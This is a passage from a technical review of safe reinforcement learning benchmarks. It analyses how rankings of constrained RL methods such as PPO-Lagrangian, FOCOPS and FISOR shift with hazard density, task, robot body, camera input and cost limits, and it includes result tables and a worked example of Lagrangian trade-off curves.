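| P3O | 47.9 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 32.1 | 26.6 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPOPID | 20.8 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| PPOSauté | 16.6 | 41.7 | 24.8 | 176.6 |

The two orders on Push have a tau of 0.6, and the two on Reach have a tau of −0.2. The order on Reach changed about as much as a random shuffle would change it, even though the difficulty stayed the same.

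With only three seeds, chance may explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. On Reach, all five methods score higher in the main results than in the repeat, which would happen only one time in 32 if each difference were equally likely to go either way. PPOSauté's reward on Reach is seven times as high in the main results, and its cost on Push is 244, compared with 48 in the repeat.

Differences like these could arise if some scores came from an outdated version of the task, as PPOSauté's level 1 scores may have. The repeat gives another reason to doubt PPOSauté's win on Reach. The scoring method may also differ, since Tomilin and colleagues refer to 128 test episodes with the finished policy in the main text, but to episodes collected during training in an appendix. They don't explain the gap between the two sets of scores.

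### How close is close enough?

Most safe methods target the cost limit, so small errors determine which of them pass. On Goal, Reach, Push and Circle, 47 of the 84 average costs for CRAX's safe methods are within two units of the limit of 25. At level 3 of Reach, CRPO earned a reward of 140.0, but its cost, which rounds to 25.0, counts as unsafe, so FOCOPS ranked first with 125.4.

A measurement can't be that exact. If a policy's cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25, the average over ten seeds and 128 episodes each still has a standard error of about 0.7, even before counting differences between the trained policies. Moving the pass mark slightly changes how stable the winners look. These counts come from applying different pass marks to the published scores:

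| Cost that counts as safe | Tasks with the same winner at levels 1 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Below 24 | 1 (Lift) |
| Below 25, as in CRAX | 2 (Lift, Push) |
| Up to 26 | 3 (Lift, Push, Circle) |
| Up to 27.5 | 4 (Lift, Push, Circle, Goal) |

The change on Goal matters most, because that task seemed to have the sharpest reversal in the benchmark. FOCOPS had the highest reward of any safe RL method at level 1, but its cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won. With a tolerance of 10%, FOCOPS wins Goal at all three levels. PPO-Lagrangian's reward still collapses at the higher levels, but this no longer changes which method wins.

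The shares of safe tasks also become more stable. With a pass mark of 27.5, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID are safe on all eight tasks at every level, and CRPO, FOCOPS and P3O on at least seven. Under the original rule, five pairs of methods switched places on this measure between levels 1 and 3. With the tolerance, none do, and tau-b rises from 0.41 to 0.69. CRPO's apparent fall from 75% to 38% disappears, because it is safe on seven tasks at each level.

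A tolerance of 10% is no more correct than zero, and an engineer with a real limit may not be able to allow any. But a conclusion about difficulty shouldn't depend on a difference of one or two unsafe steps in a thousand-step episode.

### A limit of zero

The choice of limit can matter more than the tolerance around it. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits when a single unsafe event, such as a robot hitting a person, would be catastrophic. They trained ten existing methods with a limit of zero on level 2 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on two tasks with speed limits.

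They also added two scores. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no unsafe event at all. The safe reward is the average reward when every episode with an unsafe event counts as zero:

safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

Here Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the reward and cost of episode i, N is the number of episodes, and the last factor is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise.

For four of the methods, they repeated the training with a limit of 15. One of the four is C-TRPO, a relative of CPO that changes how it measures the size of a step so that the permitted steps contain only safe policies. The safe rewards on two of the tasks were:

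| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 6.8 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| RCPO | 10 | 9.4 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 8.3 | −1.3 | 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 11 | −2.2 | 1.2 |

On both tasks, the first and last methods swap places and tau is −0.67. Some of these differences are small compared with the spread between the five seeds, but C-TRPO's rise from 0.54 to 11 on Car Circle is far larger. The robots, hazards and levels are the same in both cases, so two teams that chose different limits could report nearly opposite orders for the same tasks.

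The update rules explain part of this. With a limit of zero, CPO and C-TRPO spend much of their training on recovery steps, which only reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between these methods' updates and the direction that would raise the reward fastest. It was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little for the reward or reduced it. Lagrangian methods have a different problem. The cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can never come down after it has risen. (Wagner and colleagues left the existing methods at their library's default settings, so tuning for the stricter limit might change the order again.)

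Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, had already found that Lagrangian methods performed poorly with a cost limit of zero. On six Push tasks from Safety Gym, with four seeds each, PPO-Lagrangian got the box to the goal in at most 3% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian in at most 11%. CPO succeeded in 77% of episodes with the Point robot at level 1 and 40% at level 2, but its average cost at level 2 was about 27, compared with about 5 for each Lagrangian method.

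Changing how methods are scored can also change their order, even with no new training. Among the ten existing methods on Point Goal with a limit of zero, C-TRPO has the highest safety probability (0.88) but the lowest safe reward. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward, but two thirds of its episodes include an unsafe event. On Car Circle, PPOPID completes slightly more episodes without an unsafe event than PCPO does (91% against 89%), but its failures are much worse, so its average cost is 27, compared with 4.4 for PCPO. Which of the two is safer depends on whether a single bad episode is already a disaster or the damage adds up.

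Even the rule for ending an episode can determine whether a method stays within the usual cost limit of 25. Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Car's level 1 Push task and found an average cost of 14.4 when the episode ended at the first success, but 30.4 when the goal kept moving to a new spot until the time ran out.

Ranking the methods by their violations during training gives yet another order. At level 1 of CRAX, P3O learns faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but among four methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared, it also has the most violations on every task except Circle. Those violations would matter to someone training a real robot, but might not in simulation.

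### Changes that noise does not explain

The sceptical case is weaker against large changes that appear across many tasks. PPOCost's loss of safety is the best example. Its cost rises between levels 1 and 3 on all eight CRAX tasks. At level 3 it exceeds the limit on six of them, and the lowest of those six costs is 36.4, too high for any reasonable tolerance to excuse. With the limit loosened to 27.5, its share of safe tasks is still 88% at level 1, 38% at level 2 and 25% at level 3.

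The software may have changed between levels, so the size of the fall in PPOCost's share of safe tasks is uncertain. But the share also falls with the earlier version of the level 1 results, as expected from PPOCost's update rule. A heavier penalty might have kept PPOCost safe at level 3, but someone would have had to choose it for the harder level, whereas adaptive methods adjust the penalty automatically.

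Consistent results across many comparisons can also make up for a small number of seeds. On HASARD, PPOPID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all eighteen comparisons, with five seeds in each. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, one of them would win all eighteen less than once in 100,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. Differences in settings are a better explanation, since PPO-Lagrangian won all eight comparisons between the same two mechanisms in OmniSafe's results.

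The sceptic is therefore right that the experiments don't settle most of the close comparisons, including many of the winners on individual tasks, and that differences in reward can't be attributed to the safety mechanisms when nobody has tuned the methods properly. But the experiments do give fairly good evidence that a fixed penalty becomes unsafe on harder levels while adaptive penalties mostly stay near the limit. The evidence about how the adaptive methods rank among themselves is much weaker.

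### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would use the same software version at every level and change only one kind of difficulty at a time. The limit would have to be binding at every level, and at least some safe methods would still have to earn a substantial reward at the hardest level. Otherwise the comparison would have the same problems as CRAX's Height and Lift tasks.

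An experiment that could settle the order would also need a control that existing benchmarks lack. Researchers could train two separate batches of seeds at each level and calculate tau between the batches' rankings. If tau is 0.9 between two batches at level 1 but 0.4 between levels 1 and 3, difficulty has probably changed the order. If tau is only 0.4 between the batches too, the result is little evidence of a change. Omi and colleagues used a similar check when they compared rankings on data from different sources, such as human operators and trained agents. The average tau was about 0.17 between sources, compared with only about 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes.

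Each method should get the same amount of tuning. Tuning only at level 1 and keeping those settings would show what happens when someone develops a system on an easy task and then moves it to a hard one. Tuning again at every level would show whether the best method itself changes. The two approaches could give different results, and current benchmarks mostly do neither because they use one set of default settings throughout.

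Researchers should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, and report several limits and tolerances. Training every method at limits such as 0, 15, 25 and 35 would show whether a change in ranking holds across limits or only at one. So far, Tomilin and colleagues have varied the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian, and only between 15 and 35.

Much of this is feasible with a fast simulator. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, with ten seeds, takes two weeks on a single H100 graphics processor. Thirty tuning runs and two batches of 20 seeds for every method, task and level would take about seven times as long, or two weeks on seven processors. Each additional limit would add to that time. Using 1,000 seeds instead would take nearly four years on one processor and would be worthwhile only for methods whose results are close.

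For many questions, Jordan and colleagues recommend testing how an algorithm works instead of where it ranks, which takes less compute. For example, researchers could place 4, 7 and 10 hazards in the same arena and measure how far PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier overshoots during training. They could then repeat the runs with PPOPID's damping switched on. If the overshoot grew with the number of hazards and damping removed it, that would explain why PPO-Lagrangian loses reward on harder levels, even if the exact order of all seven methods remained uncertain.

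## Which kind of difficulty changes the order

When the ranking of methods changes, the cause could be hazard density, the task, the robot's body or what the agent can see. No benchmark varies all four separately, but one set of nine driving tasks comes close to separating the first two, because it combines three kinds of road with three traffic densities.

### Learning to drive from recordings

The driving tasks belong to DSRL, a collection of recordings for 38 safe reinforcement learning tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL is for offline learning, in which the agent trains only on recorded episodes. This avoids accidents during training, but if the agent underestimates the danger of an action that isn't in the recordings, it can't discover the mistake before the test. Offline methods therefore try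 to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

In the driving tasks, a simulated car earns reward for making progress along its route and incurs cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. The roads are easy, medium or hard, and the traffic is sparse, average or dense. Liu and colleagues recorded the data using a simulated driver and varied its aggressiveness, so the data include both careful and reckless drives.

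Traffic density roughly measures the density of hazards, since the agent can hit any other car, but traffic can also slow the agent down. A harder road mainly makes the task more difficult, though it may also give the car more chances to leave the road.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on all nine tasks. These methods differ from those in Safety Gym, CRAX and HASARD, so the results can show which kind of difficulty changes a ranking, but not whether P3O beats PPO-Lagrangian.

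| Method | How it uses the recordings |
|---|---|
| BC (behaviour cloning) | Copies the recorded actions and ignores cost |
| CDT | Predicts the next action from recent events, a target reward and a remaining cost budget |
| BCQ-Lag | Estimates the value of actions close to the recorded ones and puts a Lagrange multiplier on cost |
| CPQ | Estimates values, but penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions |
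| COptiDICE | Reweights the recordings to resemble what a good policy within the limit would experience |
| LSPC | Learns to generate actions like the recorded ones, favouring those it estimates to be better |
| FISOR | Estimates where the car can still avoid every violation, seeks reward there and limits the damage elsewhere |
| FOCAL | Divides situations as FISOR does, but adjusts its actions directly towards higher estimated value |

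The next table shows the reward, with the cost in brackets. Rewards are scaled so that 0 equals the worst recorded drive on that task and 1 equals the best. The cost is divided by the limit of 5 per episode, so a policy is safe if the number in brackets is at most 1. Each score is an average over three seeds, with 20 test episodes per seed.

| Road, traffic | BC | CDT | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE | LSPC | FISOR | FOCAL |
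|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 0.32 (4.73) | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.99 (14.00) | −0.06 (0.24) | 0.94 (18.21) | 0.50 (1.57) | 0.38 (0.53) | 0.26 (0.31) |
| Easy, average | 0.22 (2.68) | 0.27 (0.24) | 0.54 (10.35) | −0.06 (0.24) | 0.74 (14.81) | 0.58 (1.45) | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.26 (0.51) |
| Easy, dense | 0.20 (1.70) | 0.43 (2.31) | 0.40 (6.64) | −0.06 (0.29) | 0.60 (11.27) | 0.57 (1.81) | 0.36 (0.25) | 0.30 (0.54) |
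| Medium, sparse | 0.53 (1.74) | 0.26 (2.20) | 0.93 (7.48) | −0.08 (0.18) | 0.64 (7.26) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.42 (0.22) | 0.64 (0.92) |
| Medium, average | 0.66 (2.94) | 0.28 (2.13) | 0.60 (6.35) | −0.08 (0.28) | 0.73 (8.35) | 0.90 (1.21) | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.94) |
| Medium, dense | 0.65 (3.79) | 0.29 (0.77) | 0.64 (3.78) | −0.08 (0.20) | 0.91 (9.52) | 0.81 (0.68) | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.42 (0.79) |
| Hard, sparse | 0.28 (1.98) | 0.17 (0.47) | 0.48 (7.52) | −0.04 (0.28) | 0.34 (7.34) | 0.19 (1.20) | 0.30 (0.01) | 0.24 (0.89) |
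| Hard, average | 0.34 (3.76) | 0.28 (3.32) | 0.31 (6.06) | −0.05 (0.24) | 0.36 (7.51) | 0.33 (0.84) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.20 (0.86) |
| Hard, dense | 0.40 (5.57) | 0.24 (1.49) | 0.39 (5.11) | −0.04 (0.24) | 0.42 (8.11) | 0.52 (1.28) | 0.30 (0.34) | 0.30 (0.59) |

### Roads against traffic

For six of the eight methods, changing the road or the traffic does not change whether they are safe. CPQ, FISOR and FOCAL stay within the limit on all nine tasks, while BC, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE exceed it on all nine. CPQ's safety means little, since it earns less reward than the worst recorded drive on every task, presumably because its car hardly moves.

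CDT and LSPC are each safe on some tasks, with no clear pattern. When traffic goes from sparse to dense, CDT becomes unsafe on easy and hard roads but safe on medium ones. LSPC is safe on medium roads in sparse or dense traffic but not in average traffic, while on hard roads it is safe only in average traffic.

The road affects rewards much more than the traffic does. The average over the eight methods is 0.38 on easy roads, 0.52 on medium ones and 0.27 on hard ones, but it stays between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three traffic densities. (Medium roads aren't necessarily the easiest to drive, since each task has its own best and worst recorded drives.)

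Changes in traffic and changes in road affect the order by reward about equally. Kendall's tau for these scores averages 0.62 between tasks that differ only in traffic and 0.58 between tasks that differ only in road. CPQ raises both figures because it always comes last, and without it they are 0.50 and 0.43. So harder roads change the scores a lot, but they don't reorder the methods much more than traffic does.

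Which safe method earns the highest reward depends more on road difficulty than on traffic density. On easy roads, FISOR ranks first at every density. On medium roads, LSPC ranks first at two densities and FOCAL at one. On hard roads, FISOR ranks first in sparse traffic, LSPC ranks first in average traffic, and FISOR and FOCAL tie in dense traffic. If a shared first place counts as a match, the top method stays the same in five of nine comparisons between traffic densities on the same type of road, but in only two of nine between road types at the same density.

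That difference depends heavily on LSPC, which wins three tasks with costs of 0.91, 0.68 and 0.84 and exceeds the limit on the other six. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tested LSPC on the nine tasks and found it safe on only two, neither of which it wins in the table. The limits there were looser (an average over 10, 20 and 40), which should have made LSPC safe on more tasks. Without LSPC, FISOR would win or share first place on seven tasks, and FOCAL would win the other two, both on medium roads.

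The published standard deviations don't help determine how much of this is due to chance. For CDT and LSPC, those in Keswani and colleagues' table match those in *Beyond Hard Constraints* to the last digit on all nine tasks, for both reward and cost, even though the averages differ. They probably describe a different set of runs.

### Every task has its own recordings

A more basic problem with the grid is that each of the nine tasks has its own 1,000 recorded drives, so moving to denser traffic or a harder road also changes the training data. The highest cost of any recorded drive is 85 on easy and hard roads but only 50 on medium ones. *CDCP* (2026), which introduces a method that trains one policy on all nine tasks, describes the tasks' observations, actions, rewards and costs as varying substantially. A method that scores poorly in dense traffic may just have had fewer good drives to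 learn from.

The grid leaves the effect of traffic on the order of the eight methods very uncertain, because two sets of results disagree on whether traffic raises or lowers the cost of even the simplest method, behaviour cloning (BC). In the table above, BC's normalised cost on medium roads rises with traffic, from 1.74 to 2.94 and then 3.79. In the scores that Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) list in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it falls from 3.34 to 2.53 and then 1.47. A different cost limit can't explain these opposite trends, because BC ignores the limit, so changing it would multiply all of BC's normalised costs by the same number.

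The effect of road difficulty is no more certain. TraC sorts the recordings into desirable and undesirable drives and learns from the difference. Su and colleagues report that it earns higher rewards on hard roads (0.39 to 0.44) than on medium ones (0.32 to 0.34). *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three limits but reports rewards for TraC of 0.35 to 0.45 on hard roads and 0.74 to 0.80 on medium ones.

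The top method also changes much less from task to task in these two papers. In each, the paper's own new method is safe on all nine tasks and, apart from one tie, always has the highest reward among the safe methods. That could mean a good enough method leads whatever the road or traffic, but developers also have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Neither paper includes the other's new method.

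The results are even harder to combine because the papers use different limits. Keswani and colleagues use 5, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10, and Liu and colleagues average over 10, 20 and 40. A better grid would fix the limit and give every task recordings of comparable quality. The current grid gives weak evidence that the road has more effect than traffic on which method ranks first, and no good evidence that either has more effect on the full ranking.

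### Changing the level, the robot or the task

DSRL also allows a broader comparison. It has recordings from Safety-Gymnasium for two robots, Point and Car, on four tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) at levels 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tested seven methods on all sixteen combinations: BC, a version of BC that copies only safe recordings, CDT, BCQ-Lag, CPQ, COptiDICE and BEAR-Lag, a relative of BCQ-Lag. One can therefore change the level, the robot or the task while keeping the other two fixed, and see how much the order by reward changes:

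| What changes | What stays the same | Comparisons | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 2 | Robot and task | 8 | 0.65 |
| Point to Car | Task and level | 8 | 0.46 |
| One task to another | Robot and level | 24 | 0.13 |

Raising the level changes the order of the methods least. On Goal with the Point robot, no pair of methods switches places, although two methods tie at level 2. Switching to another robot changes the order more, and switching to another task changes most of it. With only eight comparisons for each kind of change, the difference between the effects of level and robot could be partly luck, but the task has a much larger effect than either.

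CPQ's rank depends strongly on the task. With both robots at both levels, it earns the most reward of the seven methods on Button but ranks last or second to last on Circle.

The ranking by reward includes methods that exceed the cost limit, and CPQ's costs on Button are between 3 and 13 times that limit. The table therefore shows where methods earn reward, not which one an engineer should choose. Each combination of task and level also has its own recordings, as in the driving grid. If the recordings differ more between tasks than between levels, that alone could produce the same pattern.

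The order can change even between near copies of a task. DSRL includes a second simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym, with its own Circle task for a car. Liu and colleagues call the two simulators' definitions of the task almost identical, but episodes have 500 steps in Safety-Gymnasium and 300 in Bullet, and the simulated time per step also differs. CDT ranks fifth of seven by reward on the level 1 Safety-Gymnasium version but first on the Bullet version, while CPQ moves from last to third. The tau between the two orders is 0.14.

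Liu and colleagues suggest that short episodes may make training easier, but the cars and sensors also differ, so episode length is only one possible explanation. This is still about as large a change as replacing the task with a completely different one, and it comes from details that a difficulty level doesn't normally specify.

### The robot's body

The oldest results by robot come from Safety Gym. These are the retained rewards of its two Lagrangian methods on the simple Point robot, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo:

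| Method | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |

The robot's body clearly affects how much reward the safe methods keep. Dividing by PPO's reward on the same robot already accounts for Doggo being hard to control, so the collapse in this ratio on Doggo means that walking safely is much harder for these methods than walking without safety constraints.

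The order doesn't reverse, though. TRPO-Lagrangian has a large lead on Point, the two methods tie on Car, and both fail on Doggo. Someone who tested only on Point would expect TRPO-Lagrangian to have a clear advantage, but that advantage disappears on Car, which is still a fairly simple robot. The averages by level don't show this because TRPO-Lagrangian leads in both.

The rankings change more across a wider range of robot bodies. Keswani and colleagues also tested their eight methods on five robots that walk, hop or swim, all with the task of moving forward under a speed limit. The average tau between two robots' reward rankings is 0.26. COptiDICE earns the most reward on the four-legged Ant but the second least on the two-legged Walker.

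Much of that reordering involves unsafe methods. LSPC stays within the limit on all five robots and ranks first or ties for first among the safe methods on four of them, so choosing it based on one robot would usually have worked well for the next. However, *Beyond Hard Constraints* found LSPC over the limit on two of the same robots, the Swimmer and the Hopper, even with looser limits. LSPC's consistent lead may therefore be specific to one set of experiments. The recordings and the speed limits also differ between robots.

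*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots than Safety Gym, makes the most direct claim that the choice of method depends on the robot's body. It reports that Lagrangian and hierarchical methods suit different robots. A hierarchical method lets an ordinary policy propose an action, then corrects it if it looks unsafe. The correction depends on predicting what the robot will do next, so it plausibly works better for some bodies than others.

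*GUARD* also reports that CPO and similar methods struggle once a task becomes complex enough. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, CPO was safe on running tasks even with many-jointed robots, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the robot's body.

The CRAX results don't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the task, because Tomilin and colleagues evaluated only one robot per task. FOCOPS's weakness on the walking tasks could therefore come from the robots' legs, from having to move forward, or from both. The software supports four robots for the Goal, Push and Circle tasks and seven for Velocity, so Goal could be run with the six-legged spider as well as the rolling robot, which would help to settle the question.

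### What the agent can see

CRAX includes a fairly clean test of how sensory input affects the methods, because the tasks, robots and hazards stayed the same while the input changed. The agent normally receives exact readings of its own movement and of the direction and distance of nearby objects. Tomilin and colleagues replaced these with 64-by-64-pixel colour images, either from a camera on the robot or from one that watches it from outside. They trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS with each kind of input on level 1 of Goal, Push and Circle, using ten seeds.

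All four methods earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the sensor readings, and least with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block in Push with the outside camera. The safe methods also had more trouble staying within the limit when they used a camera, especially the outside one, and the results varied more between seeds.

PPO had no safety limit to respect, so its losses show that much of the difficulty is unrelated to safety. An agent has to find the goal and the hazards in the image before it can decide how to move between them. On the other five CRAX tasks, no method, including PPO, learned a useful policy from images, so those tasks can't be used to rank safety methods with camera input.

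Tomilin and colleagues mainly found that every method does worse with cameras. They don't report that cameras favour one safety mechanism over another, and the wider variation between seeds would make a change in ranking hard to detect. They ran the comparison only at level 1, so it doesn't show whether cameras and extra hazards together would hurt some methods more than others.

HASARD's ranking is fairly stable, so learning from images doesn't necessarily make a ranking unstable. HASARD also includes tests with simpler visual input. In a segmented image, each type of object has its own fixed colour, so the agent no longer has to recognise a bystander from its texture and shape. In a depth image, each pixel gives a distance, which makes a steep drop easier to see.

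These tests change what the agent sees without changing the game. If PPO-Lagrangian caught up with PPOPID when both received segmented images, its weakness in the normal game would come at least partly from trouble interpreting what it sees. If every method improved by a similar amount, visual difficulty would be limiting all of them. Researchers would have to run all the safe methods with each kind of image at the same level to find out whether visual difficulty changes the ranking.

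### Which differences matter most

The evidence that the order changes is strongest for differences in task. In DSRL, methods that lead on one task often trail on another, even when the robot and the level stay the same. The best methods in CRAX also differ from task to task, but so do the robots. The robot's body probably changes the order too, especially when the robots move in very different ways, but nearly every safe method may fail with the most difficult bodies, leaving no useful order.

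The evidence that adding hazards changes the order of methods is weaker. In DSRL, the order changes less between difficulty levels than between robots or tasks, and on CRAX's Reach task, the order by reward stayed the same when hazards were added between levels 2 and 3. For methods that adjust to the cost they observe, a test on the same task and robot with fewer hazards probably predicts their order better than a test on a different task or robot with the intended number of hazards.

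Harder roads and camera images clearly change how much reward methods earn, and both can push all methods towards failure. There is not yet good evidence that either favours particular methods. When resources for testing are limited, it therefore seems safer to remove some of the hazards than to replace the robot or simplify its task.

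## Whether safety costs more reward as hazards multiply

On Safety Gym, every safe method kept a smaller share of PPO's reward at level 2 than at level 1. The reward lost to safety can be measured in two ways: as the total an agent gives up to stay within a fixed cost limit, or as the amount it gives up for each further unit of cost it avoids. As hazards multiply, the total can rise while the amount per unit falls. Both measures also depend on the best safe policy that exists, but benchmarks only record the policies that particular methods learned.

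### The trade-off curve and its slope

V(d) is the highest average reward that any policy can earn with an average cost of at most d. Plotting V against d gives the trade-off curve. The curve never falls as d rises, because a policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, and it goes flat once the limit no longer reduces the best achievable reward. If U is the highest average reward without a limit, the reward lost at limit d is U − V(d). The slope, V′(d), is the rate at which reward falls as the limit tightens.

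This slope equals the multiplier that a Lagrangian method searches for. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove the general result by differentiation and illustrate it with a firm that buys raw materials. The multiplier on a material is the extra profit from one more unit, which is also the most the firm would pay for that unit. In safe reinforcement learning, the limit on cost corresponds to the supply of raw material. If the limit doesn't bind, raising it adds no reward, so the multiplier is zero.

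A slightly different argument also covers curves with corners. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier at limit d. If every unit of cost above d is charged at λ*, and every unit below it earns a refund at the same rate, no policy π can do better than V(d):

R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) ≤ V(d)

Now take the best policy for some other limit d′. It earns V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

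The right-hand side is a line with slope λ* that touches the curve at d and never goes below it. Where the curve is smooth, only the tangent does this, so λ* is the curve's slope at d. At a corner, several lines do this, and the slope of any of them can serve as the multiplier.

The first inequality assumes that penalizing cost can achieve exactly what limiting it achieves. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this for bounded rewards in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, provided that some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit. Their proof depends on the curve being concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the limit loosens.

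V is concave because an agent can choose at random between policies. Suppose it tosses a coin before each episode to pick either the best policy for a limit of 10 or the best policy for a limit of 30. Its average cost is at most 20, and its average reward is halfway between V(10) and V(30), so V(20) must be at least that high. The same argument holds for any two limits and any odds. An agent that has to reduce its cost will first give up the shortcuts that earn the least reward per unit of cost, so each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much reward as the last.

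Paternain and colleagues don't use the coin. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Any weighted average of two such descriptions also describes a policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original two policies' rewards and costs. A neural network can't represent every policy exactly, but if its action probabilities are within ε of the right ones, these shares of time are off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so the guarantee is only useful for a very accurate network.

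### A detour and a shortcut

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes in each episode. The detour earns 4 and has no cost. The shortcut earns 10 and crosses h hazards, each of which adds 1 to the cost. The limit is an average cost of 2 per episode. If the robot takes the shortcut in a share p of episodes, it earns 4 + 6p at a cost of hp. When h is more than 2, the limit allows p = 2/h, so

V(2) = 4 + 12/h, with slope 6/h

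| Hazards on the shortcut | Episodes using the shortcut | Best reward | Total loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

With 12 hazards instead of 4, the robot loses more reward in total to the cost limit (5 rather than 3), but tightening the limit by one unit, from 2 to 1, would reduce its reward by less (0.5 rather than 1.5). Each unit of permitted cost lets it cross the hazards on a quarter of its trips when there are 4, but on only a twelfth when there are 12. In the dense version, it therefore already takes the detour most of the time, and a tighter limit changes fewer trips.

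(If the limit applied to every single episode instead of the average, the robot would have to take the detour every time. It would earn 4 in both versions, and the extra hazards would make no difference.)

So far the detour has stayed the same, but in a real arena extra hazards probably make it longer too. If the detour earns a instead of 4, then

total loss = (10 − a)(1 − 2/h), and slope = (10 − a)/h

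With 12 hazards, reducing the detour's reward from 4 to 1 lowers the best reward from 5 to 2.5 and raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.75. That is still below the slope of 1.5 in the original sparse version. The slope rises above its original value only if the reward gap between the two routes grows by a larger factor than the number of hazards on the shortcut. For example, if the hazards increase from 4 to 5 while the detour's reward falls from 4 to 1, the gap grows by half and the number of hazards by a quarter, so the slope rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

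Denser hazards make detours longer, which alone would call for a higher penalty weight. But they also make each shortcut use up more of the limit, so the right weight doesn't always rise.

The example also shows why the right multiplier can be hard to use. With 4 hazards and a multiplier of exactly 1.5, both routes are worth 4 once the cost penalty is subtracted. The robot should always take the shortcut if the multiplier is slightly lower, and always take the detour if it is slightly higher. No fixed multiplier makes the half-and-half mix better than every other choice, and an adaptive multiplier may oscillate around 1.5. This could partly explain why Stooke and colleagues saw the cost and the multiplier oscillate during training.

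### What happens when researchers change the limit

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, then plotted reward against cost. The slope of this trade-off curve differed between tasks, and also between cost limits on the same task.

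They also trained adaptive methods at two limits, with ten seeds each. The table shows PPO-Lagrangian's rewards on the four tasks for the simple Point robot, with the cost in brackets. The last column is the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost.

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 25 | Reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.83 (25.52) | 0.98 |
| Button | 0.47 (7.78) | 5.59 (26.73) | 0.27 |
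| Push | 0.59 (8.88) | 4.38 (25.35) | 0.23 |
| Circle | 42.43 (9.61) | 41.80 (19.94) | −0.06 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduces reward by 71% on Goal but not at all on Circle. A tighter limit can't raise the highest achievable reward, so the negative figure for Circle is presumably noise. A limit of 25 is therefore much more restrictive on some tasks than on others, even though benchmarks use the same limit for every task.

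The limit also affects which method ranks first. On Button, PPO-Lagrangian is the only one of three methods that stays within a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, it goes slightly over, and the version with a PID multiplier earns the most reward within the limit. But all four of these tasks are at level 1, so the measurements don't show how adding hazards changes a curve.

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted its cost to each limit, but tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it by 10 increased it. A concave curve would produce this pattern. If the robot with 12 hazards on its shortcut also had a middle route that earned 8 and crossed 2 hazards, tightening the limit from 2 to 1 would reduce its reward by 2, while loosening it from 2 to 3 would add only 0.2. But a tight limit may also make the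 task harder to learn, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

The HASARD experiments are a reason to take that second explanation seriously. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian on level 1 of each task with a higher and a lower limit. Stricter limits lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the limit. They also built a version with hard constraints, in which a violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. In that version, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down a cave, it earned 194, compared with 147 under the usual limit of 50.

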